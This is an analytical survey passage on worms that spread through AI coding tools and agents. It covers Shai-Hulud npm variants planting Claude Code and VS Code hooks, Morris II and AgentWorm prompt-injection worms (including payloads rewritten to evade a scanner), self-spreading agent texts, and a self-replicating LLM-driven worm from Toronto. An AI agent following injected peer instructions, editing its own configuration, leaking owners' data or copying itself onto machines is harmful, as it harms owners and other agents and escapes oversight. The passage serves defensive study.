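Companies roughly agree on the number of packages but not on the number of versions. WorkOS compares version counts of 1,381 from Aikido, more than 1,700 from the software company JFrog and 2,234 from SafeDep. Some of the difference comes from how they counted. SafeDep found 1,684 versions in the registry, and its records of past uploads added 550 removed versions that a researcher starting a day later would have missed.

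The often-quoted figure of 2 billion is the packages' combined monthly downloads, including safe versions. It indicates how widely developers use the packages but is a poor measure of how many people got the worm. Two of the packages, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, come with ESLint, a common tool for checking JavaScript, so many developers had them without choosing to install them.

This wave also shows why attackers want more than one way to start a worm. Version 12 of npm does not run a new package's installation scripts by default, so the infected packages could not start the malware during an ordinary installation with that version. A hook in a repository doesn't depend on npm. The VS Code task started a script in the Claude folder, and the Claude Code hook started one in the VS Code folder, so a reviewer who looked at only one folder would have seen only half of the setup.

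SafeDep also found a program that watched for a revoked token, as in Hades, but here the attacker could supply the command it would run. JFrog found the installer for this program but nothing that started it, and advised against calling it active without evidence from an infected machine.

OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) reports that five repositories with infected settings were still online on August 9. One was linked from the official MCP Registry's entry for V.A.P.E., a server that offers security tools for cryptocurrency. The package listed in the entry for users to install was clean. The linked source code was dangerous only to people who downloaded it and opened it in Claude Code or VS Code, so the route was less direct than OX Security suggests when it describes the worm as "delivered directly" through the registry.

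A careful user might read a server's source code before installing it, as is commonly advised. In this case, that was riskier than installing the package, unless the user read the code on GitHub's website, which would not have started the hook.

OX Security blames npm and GitHub for responding slowly. Two infected packages stayed on npm for three days. On July 28, a week before the attack, GitHub had announced that it would scan npm packages for malware when people published them. OX Security takes this as a sign that the attackers tested their malware against the new scanner, but its only evidence is the timing. The attackers may have used code that the scanner happened not to recognize.

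#### Tensorlake

The same methods still worked in October, when attackers added a worm to the npm package of Tensorlake, which sells cloud services for running AI agents' code. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that the first malicious commit appeared in the company's repository on October 7 under a maintainer's name. A day later, the repository's own release process published the infected version.

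The malware collected settings and MCP files from Claude, Cursor, Windsurf and other tools, along with the usual keys and tokens. It also wrote hooks for Claude Code and VS Code into any repository it could reach. It read its server's address from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, which lets attackers change the address without altering the malware. If the server was unavailable, the worm could put the stolen data in a public GitHub repository.

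npm no longer offers the infected version. Only one package was affected in this case, far fewer than in August, but it was one that people building agents were likely to install.

### The comparison with AutoRun

OX Security compares downloading a repository in 2026 with plugging in an unknown USB drive in the late 2000s. At that time, a Windows feature called AutoRun let a file on a disc or drive specify a program for the computer to start. Worms used AutoRun to spread between computers on USB drives, and Microsoft eventually had to disable it. OX Security wants the makers of editors and coding agents to treat project settings similarly.

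The comparison is good in several respects. People expect a drive or a code project to do nothing until they choose a file to run. In both cases, a convenience feature runs a command chosen by whoever last changed the contents. An infected computer can then write the same file to every drive or repository it can reach.

Cloning a repository only downloads its files, so OX Security slightly overstates the risk when it describes cloning as enough to start the worm. Kurmi and WorkOS both say the danger begins when someone opens the project in a tool that runs its commands. A developer can therefore download a repository and inspect its settings in a plain text editor before opening it in such a tool. A USB drive was harder to check safely on a computer with AutoRun enabled, because plugging it in to check it could run the malware.

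A repository can also spread a worm much faster than a drive can. Someone has to carry a drive from one computer to the next, while a single commit can reach a whole company the next time its developers update their copies. But Git records each change, so once the owner knows what to look for, she can find when the files appeared and which account added them, even if the author's name is false.

VS Code already has part of the protection OX Security asks for, since it does not run a project's automatic tasks until the user allows them. OX Security objects that one click on "Yes, I trust the authors" removes this protection. Turning off every command in project settings would close this gap, but many teams use hooks to check code or block dangerous actions. A Claude Code setting lets a company allow only the hooks its administrators have approved, which would keep the useful ones and stop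 those that arrive with a repository.

Even that setting would not stop the Cursor rule. Windows could stop AutoRun worms by ignoring one kind of file, but a coding agent has to read a project's files to do its work, and any of those files can contain instructions.

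## How malicious instructions copy themselves from agent to agent

Miasma left a written instruction for Cursor in the projects it infected, but copied itself using ordinary code. Researchers have also built worms made of text that agents pass to each other. An agent saves a malicious message in a workspace file, later reads it as its own standing instructions, and sends it to another agent.

### Morris II

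In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described Morris II, a worm for AI email assistants. They named it after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. The assistants used retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model wrote a reply, the assistant searched a store of old emails for those most relevant to the new message and added them to the context window. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025), which repeats the attack, notes that the researchers built their store from Hillary Clinton's emails.

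The attack started with an email containing instructions for the model. In the version *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* reproduces, the instructions tell the model to copy the malicious text into every reply and to add the email addresses it has read. The recipient's assistant stores the reply like any other email. If the assistant later retrieves that email while answering someone else, the text goes out again. The same paper found that the attack still worked on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024.

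Morris II was active only while the search kept finding the malicious email. It did not change the assistants' standing instructions, and the assistants did little besides write email. The model in Morris II only copied the text, and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes Morris II from worms in which a model runs the attack itself by studying each new machine, writing an attack for it and starting another copy there.

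Later demonstrations stored the text more permanently. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants and used Git repositories to store its instructions and pass them on.

### One infection, step by step

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published AgentWorm, a worm for OpenClaw. An attacker can gain much more from compromising OpenClaw than from compromising an email assistant, because OpenClaw can usually run commands. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the change as a move from poisoning a document store to persistently compromising the agent.

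One recorded run involves three agents, Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice is already infected. When Bob joins the group chat, Alice welcomes it and asks it to add setup steps to its AGENTS.md file. Bob's model concludes that it needs to update the file and complete a "worker registration". Bob edits the file 25 seconds after Alice's message and runs the worm's command 12 seconds later. Then Carol joins and says hello. Bob's new instructions apply to new messages, so Bob welcomes Carol and asks it to add the same steps, less than two minutes after Alice's message.

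The worm makes two additions to AGENTS.md. The first, in the section on starting a session, makes the agent run the payload every session. The second is a rule for group chats that makes the agent send the worm's text during ordinary conversation. Because the two are separate, the agent can keep spreading the worm even if the payload fails.

Besides the payloads that wasted resources and collected details of the host, the researchers tested one that fetched new instructions from a web address whenever the agent started. An attacker could use this payload to change what infected agents do without infecting them again.

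Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not a conventional jailbreak, in which someone gets a model to break rules it recognizes. Bob's reasoning makes sense if Alice has the authority to give setup instructions. The problem is that the model has to infer who has that authority from the wording of a message.

### Success rates by model and route

The researchers tested three routes from an infected agent to another agent. The infected agent could share a link to a page of setup instructions, recommend a malicious skill, or paste the worm's text into the chat. They combined each route with each of the three payloads and ran every combination 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials on unmodified OpenClaw.

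A trial counted as a success only if the worm's text was in the target's AGENTS.md file, the payload ran after a restart, and the target then included the worm's text in its answer to a harmless request in a new channel. The researchers confirmed that the payload had run by looking for a file it left behind. The attack success rate, or the share of trials that met all three conditions, was 63%.

| Model | Link | Skill | Direct text | All routes, first attempt | All routes, up to three attempts |
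|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 22% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 46% | 63% |

The skill route was the most effective for every model except Minimax-M2.5. GLM-5 resisted most of the links and direct messages but followed the malicious skill 90% of the time, so a model that handles suspicious messages well may still follow a malicious skill. However, Zhang and colleagues list "pre-installed skill packages" among the parts of the experiment they scripted. The 82% figure may therefore reflect what agents do with a malicious skill more than how often they would choose to install one.

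The paper's results don't support its further claim that success depends entirely on the route and not on the payload. The payload that collected host details succeeded in 69% of trials, and the one that fetched new instructions in 57%. With GLM-5 and direct text, the rates were 62% and 16%. The route mattered more overall, but the payload clearly affected how some models responded.

Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model, partly because it often refused at startup to run a command it had already saved. It saved the worm in 65% of trials, sent it to other agents in 55%, and ran the payload in 48%. Zhang and colleagues call agents that spread the worm without running its payload "asymptomatic carriers". Blocking dangerous commands would protect the owner of such an agent from some of the damage, but it would not protect the other agents in the channel.

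#### The effect of asking again

An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, each with up to eight turns of conversation. If the target hesitated, the infected agent followed up with more justification. Across the five models, the average success rate rose from 46% on the first attempt to 63% by the last.

A refusal is therefore weaker protection than it appears, since the worm can try again without penalty. But the repeated attempts were not independent. GLM-5 complied on the first attempt 48% of the time. Three independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded in about 86% of trials, but the actual figure was 56%. Part of the reason is probably that GLM-5 consistently resisted some combinations of route and payload, so retrying them made little difference.

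Once the worm was in the file, no agent removed it without being told to. In a separate test, the researchers restarted infected agents five times and found the text still there in all 90 cases.

#### What the test leaves out

All the agents ran on one computer and exchanged messages through a program that imitated a chat channel. In a real channel, other conversations make the worm's message less prominent, and people might notice one agent asking another to edit its configuration. Zhang and colleagues expect lower success rates and slower spread in practice, although they also use their laboratory rates to project an epidemic among 40,000 agents.

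The researchers also wrote the first infection into Alice's file themselves, but an attacker in the same channel could send Bob the same message that Alice did. A bigger limitation is that none of the five models tested was a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Why copied text degrades

To see how far the worm could travel, Zhang and colleagues ran 90 chains in which each newly infected agent had to infect the next. They capped each chain at five hops. Chains that used the skill lasted 4.8 hops on average, those that used the link lasted 4.1, and those that used direct text lasted 3.0. Many of the skill and link chains therefore reached the cap and might have continued.

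The difference comes from how the text is passed on. With a link, an infected agent has to reproduce only a web address, and the next agent downloads the same page as everyone before it. A skill requires only a name, and the registry supplies the file. With direct text, a language model writes out the whole worm again at every hop, and models tend to paraphrase. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, and precise instructions for editing the file became vague. The next agent was less likely to comply with the weaker version, and if it did, it had a worse copy to pass on.

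The researchers had expected this and built in a check. The infected agent asked its target to paste back the updated file, compared it word by word with the original and sent corrections. Even so, direct text infected the next agent only 74% of the time in these chains, compared with 96% for the skill.

Paraphrasing has one advantage for an attacker, because a filter that looks for an exact phrase may miss a reworded copy. Instructions passed along directly as text also don't depend on a central source. If agents instead spread a link or the name of a skill, every infected agent is left recommending something that no longer exists once the attacker's page goes offline or the registry deletes the skill.

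Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied the same problem over longer chains. Their agents talked in pairs, with ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation, so an infected agent could keep spreading a text only if it had saved something in its files. Some texts promoted an ideology, including one that began as an argument that agents owed their existence to American technology. After several hops, it had become a much duller message about the agents' dependence on the Linux system they ran on.

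That text kept spreading while it lost its original point. In AgentWorm, by contrast, the rewording made the worm less infectious. A message can therefore degrade until it no longer serves the attacker's purpose and still spread, if the request to pass it on survives.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used a language model to write many variations of each text and kept those that spread best. This search often produced texts with instructions to copy them exactly. For texts with instructions to perform a specific action, infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant.

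The file in which an agent saved the text also mattered. Most infected agents used SOUL.md, which the framework in this experiment inserted into the system prompt, and they infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved the text in other files succeeded only 17% of the time. They usually failed because they never mentioned the text, which nothing had loaded back into the model's context.

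### The same worm on Hermes Agent

Zhang and colleagues also adapted AgentWorm to Hermes Agent, which uses similar workspace files but a separate codebase. The original worm did not work there. Hermes loads only a short description of each skill at startup, so the malicious part does not enter the model's context until a task requires the full skill. A scanner with more than 65 rules also blocked all three original payloads.

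The researchers rewrote the payloads to avoid patterns the scanner recognized and hid the instruction to spread in the skill's ordinary procedure. The scanner then found nothing wrong. The adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

The result shows that OpenClaw is not the only framework with this weakness, and that a framework's design can make a worm less reliable. The 57% figure is probably on the high side, because the researchers tested only Minimax-M2.5, the model that had been easiest to infect.

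### A write, a read and an action

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe a general pattern behind these attacks. With their symbols slightly simplified, it is:

$$W(f, t_1) \prec R(f, t_2) \prec A(t_3)$$

$W(f, t_1)$ is a tainted write, in which the agent saves attacker-influenced text to file $f$ at time $t_1$. $R(f, t_2)$ is an exposed read, which loads the file's contents into the model's context at a later time $t_2$. $A(t_3)$ is a high-risk action at time $t_3$, such as sending a message to another agent, running a command or changing a configuration file. The symbol $\prec$ means "comes before".

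In the AgentWorm example, Bob's edit to AGENTS.md was the tainted write. Carol's greeting started a new session, which loaded the file and exposed the model to it. The high-risk action was Bob's message to Carol. The edit and the greeting were 55 seconds apart, but the gap could have been a week. A filter that examines one message at a time may miss the link between the edit and the later action, because by the time the agent acts, the malicious text comes from its own file rather than from an outside sender.

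Zha and Wang's worm did not need anyone to greet the agent. Many frameworks wake an agent at regular intervals to check a file of pending tasks. The worm got the agent to save the worm's text in such a file. At the next scheduled check, the model read that text and the agent had a chance to post in a shared channel.

#### From one framework to another

Zha and Wang tested three open-source frameworks, which they call A, B and C. Their program traced how each framework's code moves saved text into the model's context window and found 31 places where an attacker's text could persist. In isolated tests, a single message from an ordinary account started a chain of three infected agents in each framework.

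In one test, malicious instructions made three hops between agents running on different frameworks. The agents shared a messaging channel, and each recipient saved the instructions in its own framework's files. In another test, an infected agent with few permissions passed instructions to an agent that could run commands, and the second agent carried them out. An attacker might therefore reach a well-protected agent through a less important one that it trusts.

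Zha and Wang report that the worm spread between frameworks without any adaptation, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to redesign their worm for Hermes. The results are hard to compare because the two teams used different kinds of files. Text that lets the recipient choose where to save it may spread more easily than text written for one startup routine. Frameworks A, B and C may also be unusually similar, but nobody outside the project can check because Zha and Wang are withholding the frameworks' names while the developers work on fixes.

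Zha and Wang dealt with degradation differently from the other researchers. One model wrote candidate texts, a second summarized and paraphrased them as an agent might, and a third judged whether the result would still persuade an agent to save the message and pass it on. They report that the selected texts kept more of their intended effect than ordinary ones, but give no figures. If they are right, paraphrasing is a less reliable obstacle than the AgentWorm chains suggest.

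#### Whether reading is more dangerous than writing

Zha and Wang argue that for agents, reading data can be more dangerous than writing it. Security engineers usually worry that writing can damage data and reading can reveal secrets, but an agent may also act on what it reads. A malicious sentence in a file does nothing until the model reads it, and can then influence every tool the agent controls.

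One of their tests supports part of this. When they blocked an agent from writing files but let it send messages, the worm could no longer persist, but it could still spread because reading the message was enough. When they allowed writing and disabled messaging, the worm stayed on the machine and could not spread.

Zha and Wang give one limit to this claim. A conventional program can safely read a malicious file to check its format, as long as it returns only a short result and not the text. Reading is dangerous when it exposes a model to the text and the model can then do something harmful. For files such as AGENTS.md, the distinction between reading and writing matters less in practice, because the framework will later load whatever the agent writes there into a model's context.

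Zha and Wang tested only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small and already old by May 2026. They report that both models complied 100% of the time but don't say how many trials they ran. They conclude that the weakness lies mainly in the design of agents rather than in particular models, but the AgentWorm results, which range from 40% to 84% on the same framework, show that the choice of model also makes a large difference. They also withhold the malicious texts, the affected files and most of the measurements, so their paper is better evidence that such a worm can work than of how often it would work.

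### Tests on other models

In April 2026, Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* reported a test in a more natural setting. More than 100 agents, each acting on behalf of a person, had been using an internal platform for weeks to post in forums, send private messages and trade goods. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5.

The researchers sent one agent a message that presented the attack as a relay game. To play, the agent had to send back private data from its owner's wallet, choose another agent and forward the rules. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their limits on tool use. By then it had caused over 100 calls to language models, at the owners' expense.

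This worm stole private data at every hop, and Microsoft does not describe the agents saving the message to a file. Without that step, the worm was simpler than AgentWorm but easier to stop, because it lasted only as long as agents kept passing it on. The test was a single chain in a group of six agents, so it gives no success rate. Some agents on the platform later became harder to attack. One wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and others repeated its language when they refused requests that had worked before.

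Papadopoulos and colleagues compared more models, using texts containing instructions to do things such as advertise a cryptocurrency, delete files or run an installation script from an unknown source. They developed most of these texts against Claude Haiku 4.5, and the texts usually also worked on Gemini 3 Flash.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the worm directly in its SOUL.md file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. They also tried and failed to write new texts that would infect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant too, though less so when its SOUL.md file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. All the researchers are Anthropic employees or members of its fellows program, which is a possible conflict of interest because an Anthropic model did best, but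 they also report that another Anthropic model was easy to infect.

A text designed to steal secrets failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 even after repeated attempts to improve it, but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. This fits the same study's broader finding that harmful requests spread less well than harmless ones. Microsoft's agents gave up private data much more readily, perhaps because the message presented sharing it as part of a game, or because the models were different. Neither study shows how readily an agent would pass on a worm that asks for passwords or API keys.

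Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the text on, and agents were more suspicious of a message when they thought it came from a social network. Most of the experiments in *Mind Viruses* therefore favoured the worm by using idle agents and a direct conversation.

### The search for an outbreak

To create harder conditions, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Text-only worms failed there because other posts competed for the agents' attention, and when an agent reposted the text, its version was too diluted to infect other agents.

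The worm spread moderately only when the researchers combined text with code, and this was on Gemini 3 Flash. The post persuaded an agent to run an installation script, which overwrote the agent's SOUL.md file with an exact copy of the worm. An attacker building a practical worm would probably choose a similar combination, because it uses the model only for what ordinary code can't do.

They then looked for signs of a real outbreak in 1.4 million posts from Moltbook itself. They removed a large spam campaign, searched the rest for language such as requests to repost or to change SOUL.md, and used a model to judge the results. This left about 2,000 posts, from roughly 400 accounts, that seemed intended to spread themselves. They looked for copies by comparing links, unusual names and ten-word sequences across the whole collection.

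One post, in effect an attempt at a text worm, invited agents to write in a particular forum and told them to attach the full invitation to all their future posts and save that rule in memory. A few agents obeyed, but seven accounts that posted on the same regular schedule produced most of the copies. When those accounts stopped, the others soon stopped too. The researchers found no sign that any agent had picked up the rule from another agent that obeyed it.

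The nearest thing to an exception was Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion for agents. Posts about it continued briefly after the main account slowed down. Its installation command replaced an agent's SOUL.md file, much like the script in the experiment, but fewer than ten of the posts containing that command came from other agents. Some of the interest probably came from people who had heard about the religion and told their agents to join.

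None of these studies documents a text-only worm that kept spreading between agents outside a test. The Moltbook search is limited evidence that there hasn't been one, because it covered only one public site up to March 18, 2026. It would have missed a worm that spread in private group chats or avoided obvious words for copying and reposting.

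## How fast and how far an infection can spread

No outbreak among real agents has been documented, so estimates of how far a text-only worm could spread have to come from mathematical models. Zhang and colleagues made an estimate for AgentWorm, which gets an OpenClaw agent to save the worm's text and pass it on. They applied a standard model of infectious disease to 40,000 agents. In this model, everyone is either infected or susceptible, and those who recover can be infected again.

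### The epidemic formula

The model divides time into cycles. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts $k$ other agents and infects each with probability $s$, the attack success rate. At the start, when almost every contact is still uninfected, each infected agent causes $ks$ new infections per cycle, or two with five contacts and a 40% success rate. Owners clean a share $g$ of the infected agents in each cycle.

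One infected agent therefore becomes $1 + ks$ infected agents after one cycle, if nobody cleans any. Continuous growth at rate $\beta$ multiplies a number by $e^{\beta}$ per cycle, so the matching rate is $\beta = \ln(1 + ks)$. Cleanup leaves a share $1 - g$ still infected, which gives a cleanup rate of $\gamma = -\ln(1 - g)$. If $I$ is the infected share of all agents, it changes as follows:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta I(1 - I) - \gamma I$$

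The factor $1 - I$ is there because contacting an agent that already has the worm causes no new infection. Growth slows as the worm runs out of uninfected agents, and stops when new infections only replace the ones that owners clean. The long-run infected share is then:

$$I^* = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{\beta} = 1 - \frac{-\ln(1 - g)}{\ln(1 + ks)}$$

With $k = 5$, $s = 0.4$ and $g = 0.05$, the cleanup rate is 0.051 and the growth rate is $\ln 3$, or 1.099. Dividing the cleanup rate by the growth rate gives 0.047, so about 95% of agents are infected in the long run. If the cleanup rate is higher than the growth rate, the infection dies out.

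| Contacts per cycle | Success rate | Cleaned per cycle | Long-run infected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 84% | 5% | 97% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 58% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 51% |
| 2 | 63% | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 0% (dies out) |

The success rates are the laboratory results for Kimi-K2.5 (40%), Minimax-M2.5 (84%) and all five models together (63%).

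Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the infection dies out whenever $(1 - g)(1 + ks)$ is less than 1, so frequent cleanup alone can prevent a large outbreak, although they conclude that it cannot. With five contacts, owners would have to clean more than 67% of infected agents per cycle at the 40% success rate, or more than 81% at the 84% rate. Zhang and colleagues do not say how long a cycle lasts. Owners could perhaps clean that many agents in a month, but not in an hour.

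This also makes their estimates of speed hard to use, because eight cycles could take a working day or most of a year. For agents running on Minimax-M2.5, they write in one place that the worm would infect nearly everyone in about 5 cycles, and in another that it would take 7 to 8. The higher figure fits the formula better, because starting from one infected agent and multiplying by 5.2 each cycle gives only about 3,800 infections after five cycles, less than a tenth of the 40,000.

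### How real agents differ from the model

The model assumes that an infected agent is equally likely to contact any of the other 39,999. A real OpenClaw agent exchanges messages mainly with its owner and perhaps in a few group chats. By default, it answers most unknown senders with a pairing code, so some agents may never receive a message from another agent. An infected agent would also keep contacting the same members of its group chats, so the worm could infect one whole group and spread no further. But an agent that belongs to many large channels could spread the worm much further than an average agent.

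Zhang and colleagues call five contacts per cycle conservative, but they did not measure how many contacts real agents have. The result depends heavily on this number. If owners clean half of the infected agents each cycle and the success rate is 63%, reducing the contacts from five to one lowers the final share of infected agents from half to zero.

The model uses one success rate, 40%, for every agent, which causes errors in both directions. The worm can spread without running its payload, and Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials. At that rate, the long-run infected share under heavy cleanup would be 48% instead of 37%.

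But the model also treats every contact as a new chance to infect, even if the agent has refused before. In the laboratory, GLM-5 seemed to resist some approaches consistently. If many agents always refuse, the worm can't infect every agent, however long it runs. The projection also leaves out the leading closed AI models and the way the worm's text gradually weakens as agents rewrite it.

Another assumption is that a cleaned agent is immediately as vulnerable as before. This could be true if the owner only deletes the worm's text, but an owner who has found malicious instructions in AGENTS.md may well also tighten the agent's settings or remove it from the chat. If every cleaned agent became immune, the infection would eventually die out at any cleanup rate. Before then, with five contacts, a 40% success rate and half of infections cleaned per cycle, about 63% of agents would catch the worm.

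Finally, the model's cleanup rate stays constant, even when most agents are infected. In a real outbreak, people would probably start looking for the worm once they heard of it. The model also leaves out central interventions, in which one company could protect many agents at once, for example by deleting a malicious skill from a registry or updating the framework. Such interventions mattered a great deal in the package worm outbreaks.

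### What happened with package worms

Package worms are the closest real comparison, although they spread using stolen tokens rather than through conversation. Three of the 2026 attacks give an idea of how fast attackers and defenders move.

| Attack | How quickly it spread | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Miasma, June | The same commit in five of one developer's repositories within 49 seconds | GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds |
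| Shai-Hulud variant in keyv and other packages, August | Malicious versions under 444 package names in less than four hours | npm took 72 hours to remove two of the packages, and five infected repositories were still online after five days |
| Shai-Hulud variant in Tensorlake, October | One package, published a day after the first malicious commit | npm withdrew the infected version |

The August worm published faster than people could reasonably respond. It spread unevenly because some stolen tokens give access to far more than others. A developer's token may not give access to any package that other people use, while the account stolen in May's AntV attack controlled a whole family of charting packages. An average of five contacts would hide this difference. A worm like this can spread to hundreds of packages in minutes and then stop because none of the new victims has a useful token.

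Removal also worked differently than in the model. When npm deletes an infected version, nobody can install it from the registry any more. The spread through npm therefore slowed without every developer first having to clean their machine.

The repositories lasted longer than the npm packages, so npm's removals could end only the fastest part of the attack. OX Security found that hijacked accounts were still automatically creating new infected repositories five days after the August attack began. It also counted more than 3,800 public repositories containing credentials stolen by recent Shai-Hulud variants.

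The package worms spread in short bursts that the platforms mostly stopped within days, whereas infection in the AgentWorm projection settles at a permanent level. But the worm family kept returning from April to October with new stolen accounts and modified code, so the number of infected packages online on a quiet day would have understated the danger.

These attacks are a better guide to the versions of AgentWorm that spread through a skill or a link than to the version that agents paste into private chats. A registry or web host can remove a skill or link, but stopping the pasted version would depend more on individual owners, as in the epidemic model. The numbers are not comparable, because the projection counts infected agents while the reports on package worms mostly count packages, and one infected package may have reached thousands of machines or none.

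### A worm that works out its own attacks

AgentWorm and the package worms carry their method of attack with them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Jonas Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and other institutions, describes a worm that instead uses a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. The worm is itself an AI agent, and it can infect computers that have no agent software. Several news outlets reported on the research in June 2026, including Scientific American in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026).

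#### The test

The researchers built a closed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, such as a printer and a camera. They planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some were famous software flaws, including the one that the WannaCry worm used in 2017, and others were ordinary mistakes such as default passwords. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. Each run started with one copy of the worm, which had no information about the network.

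The worm used an open-weight model published in 2025, which anyone can download and run. The researchers do not name the model, but it fits on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. They did not retrain or change it, and worked instead on the framework around it. InternetUA's *Нова тактика кібератак* (2026) incorrectly reports that they refined the model for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

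The framework divides an attack into stages. The worm scans the network, picks a machine, looks for a way in, tries to get administrator rights and then installs a copy of itself. At each step, one call to the model proposes a plan and another checks it against earlier failed attempts. Further calls choose an action, summarize the result and judge whether the worm is making progress. If it isn't, the worm tries a different weakness or another machine.

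Stolen credentials help the malware spread. When one copy finds a password, it shares it with the other copies, and any of them can use it to log in elsewhere. Several of the test machines had related passwords so that the researchers could observe this.

#### Infection figures

On average, each run identified 31.3 weaknesses, got administrator rights on 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and put a working copy of the worm on 20.4 (62%). The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The researchers also write that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but they got that figure by dividing the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 weaknesses.

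The worm got this far even though only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded. Two-thirds of the failures came from errors in the code or commands the model wrote. A failed attempt did little to slow the worm's spread, because other copies could try the same machine later and might take another approach.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The framework gave the model published information about these flaws, and the worm took over the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. An attacker could therefore get a worm like this to exploit new flaws without retraining the model or writing a finished attack for each one.

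The worm spread slowly, though, taking about five days to infect half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. WannaCry spread to hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The number of infected machines also grew roughly linearly at first, rather than at an increasing rate as in the epidemic model. One likely reason is that the copies shared enough computing power for only around ten model requests at a time, so more copies did not mean proportionally more attacks. Faster hardware and more efficient models would speed up the spread.

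#### Cost

Guan and colleagues estimate that each additional infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm can run its model on the victims' GPUs. Infected machines without a suitable GPU send their requests to those that have one.

The main experiments did not fully test whether the worm can support itself by running its model on the machines it infects. All 15 runs used a pool of 30 GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to machines with real GPUs, and it set up the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The claim therefore combines results from two experiments, and no single run showed the worm breaking into a machine, installing its model there and using that model to continue.

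Renting computing power would not be a major expense for the attacker. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) puts the rent for a suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour. The Toronto experiments used an average of two GPUs per run, which would cost roughly $340 to $670 for a week at those rates. The bigger benefit of stealing computing power is that no cloud company or model provider can shut the worm down by closing an account.

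#### Doubts about the danger

The best reason for caution about the results is that the test network was much easier to attack than a well-run real one. Every machine had a known weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers acknowledge this, and they deliberately did not teach the worm to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can go unnoticed.

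Some of the publicity claimed more than the experiment showed. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* includes the statement that "current cyber defences are not yet ready for it", but the experiment did not include those defences, so it cannot establish that. InternetUA, relaying The New York Times, quotes Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the research, as saying that only a perfectly secure system would keep the worm out. In a typical run, however, the worm failed to copy itself to 12 or 13 of the machines within a week, although all were vulnerable.

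Opinions outside the team varied. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports that some experts see no reason to panic. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, calls the worm "a confirmation" rather than a breakthrough. This view has some merit, because *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* had already shown in May that open-weight models could break into simple targets and copy themselves there. The Toronto experiment added a varied network and many generations of copies, but whether that counts as a breakthrough has little bearing on how dangerous such a worm would be.

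The need for a large GPU is a more practical limit. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them able to run the model. But many offices and homes have none, so a worm there would have to reach a suitable machine over the internet.

That limit may not last. In October, Anthropic warned that small models might be only months away from copying themselves between internet-connected gadgets without human help, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). If the gadgets could run the model themselves, the worm would no longer need a powerful machine nearby. The Toronto results do not test this forecast, because the infected devices relied on a model running elsewhere.

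### An agent that borrows other people's models

Instead of installing a model, an attacker can also use one that someone has left open to the internet. The security company Sysdig observed an attacker doing this on June 12, 2026, using an exposed model to make decisions for an automated hacking tool. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware.

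In October, the security company Symantec described a more ambitious attempt. Its researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. During the summer, attackers sent the decoy the full instructions for an AI agent, apparently thinking a real model would carry them out.

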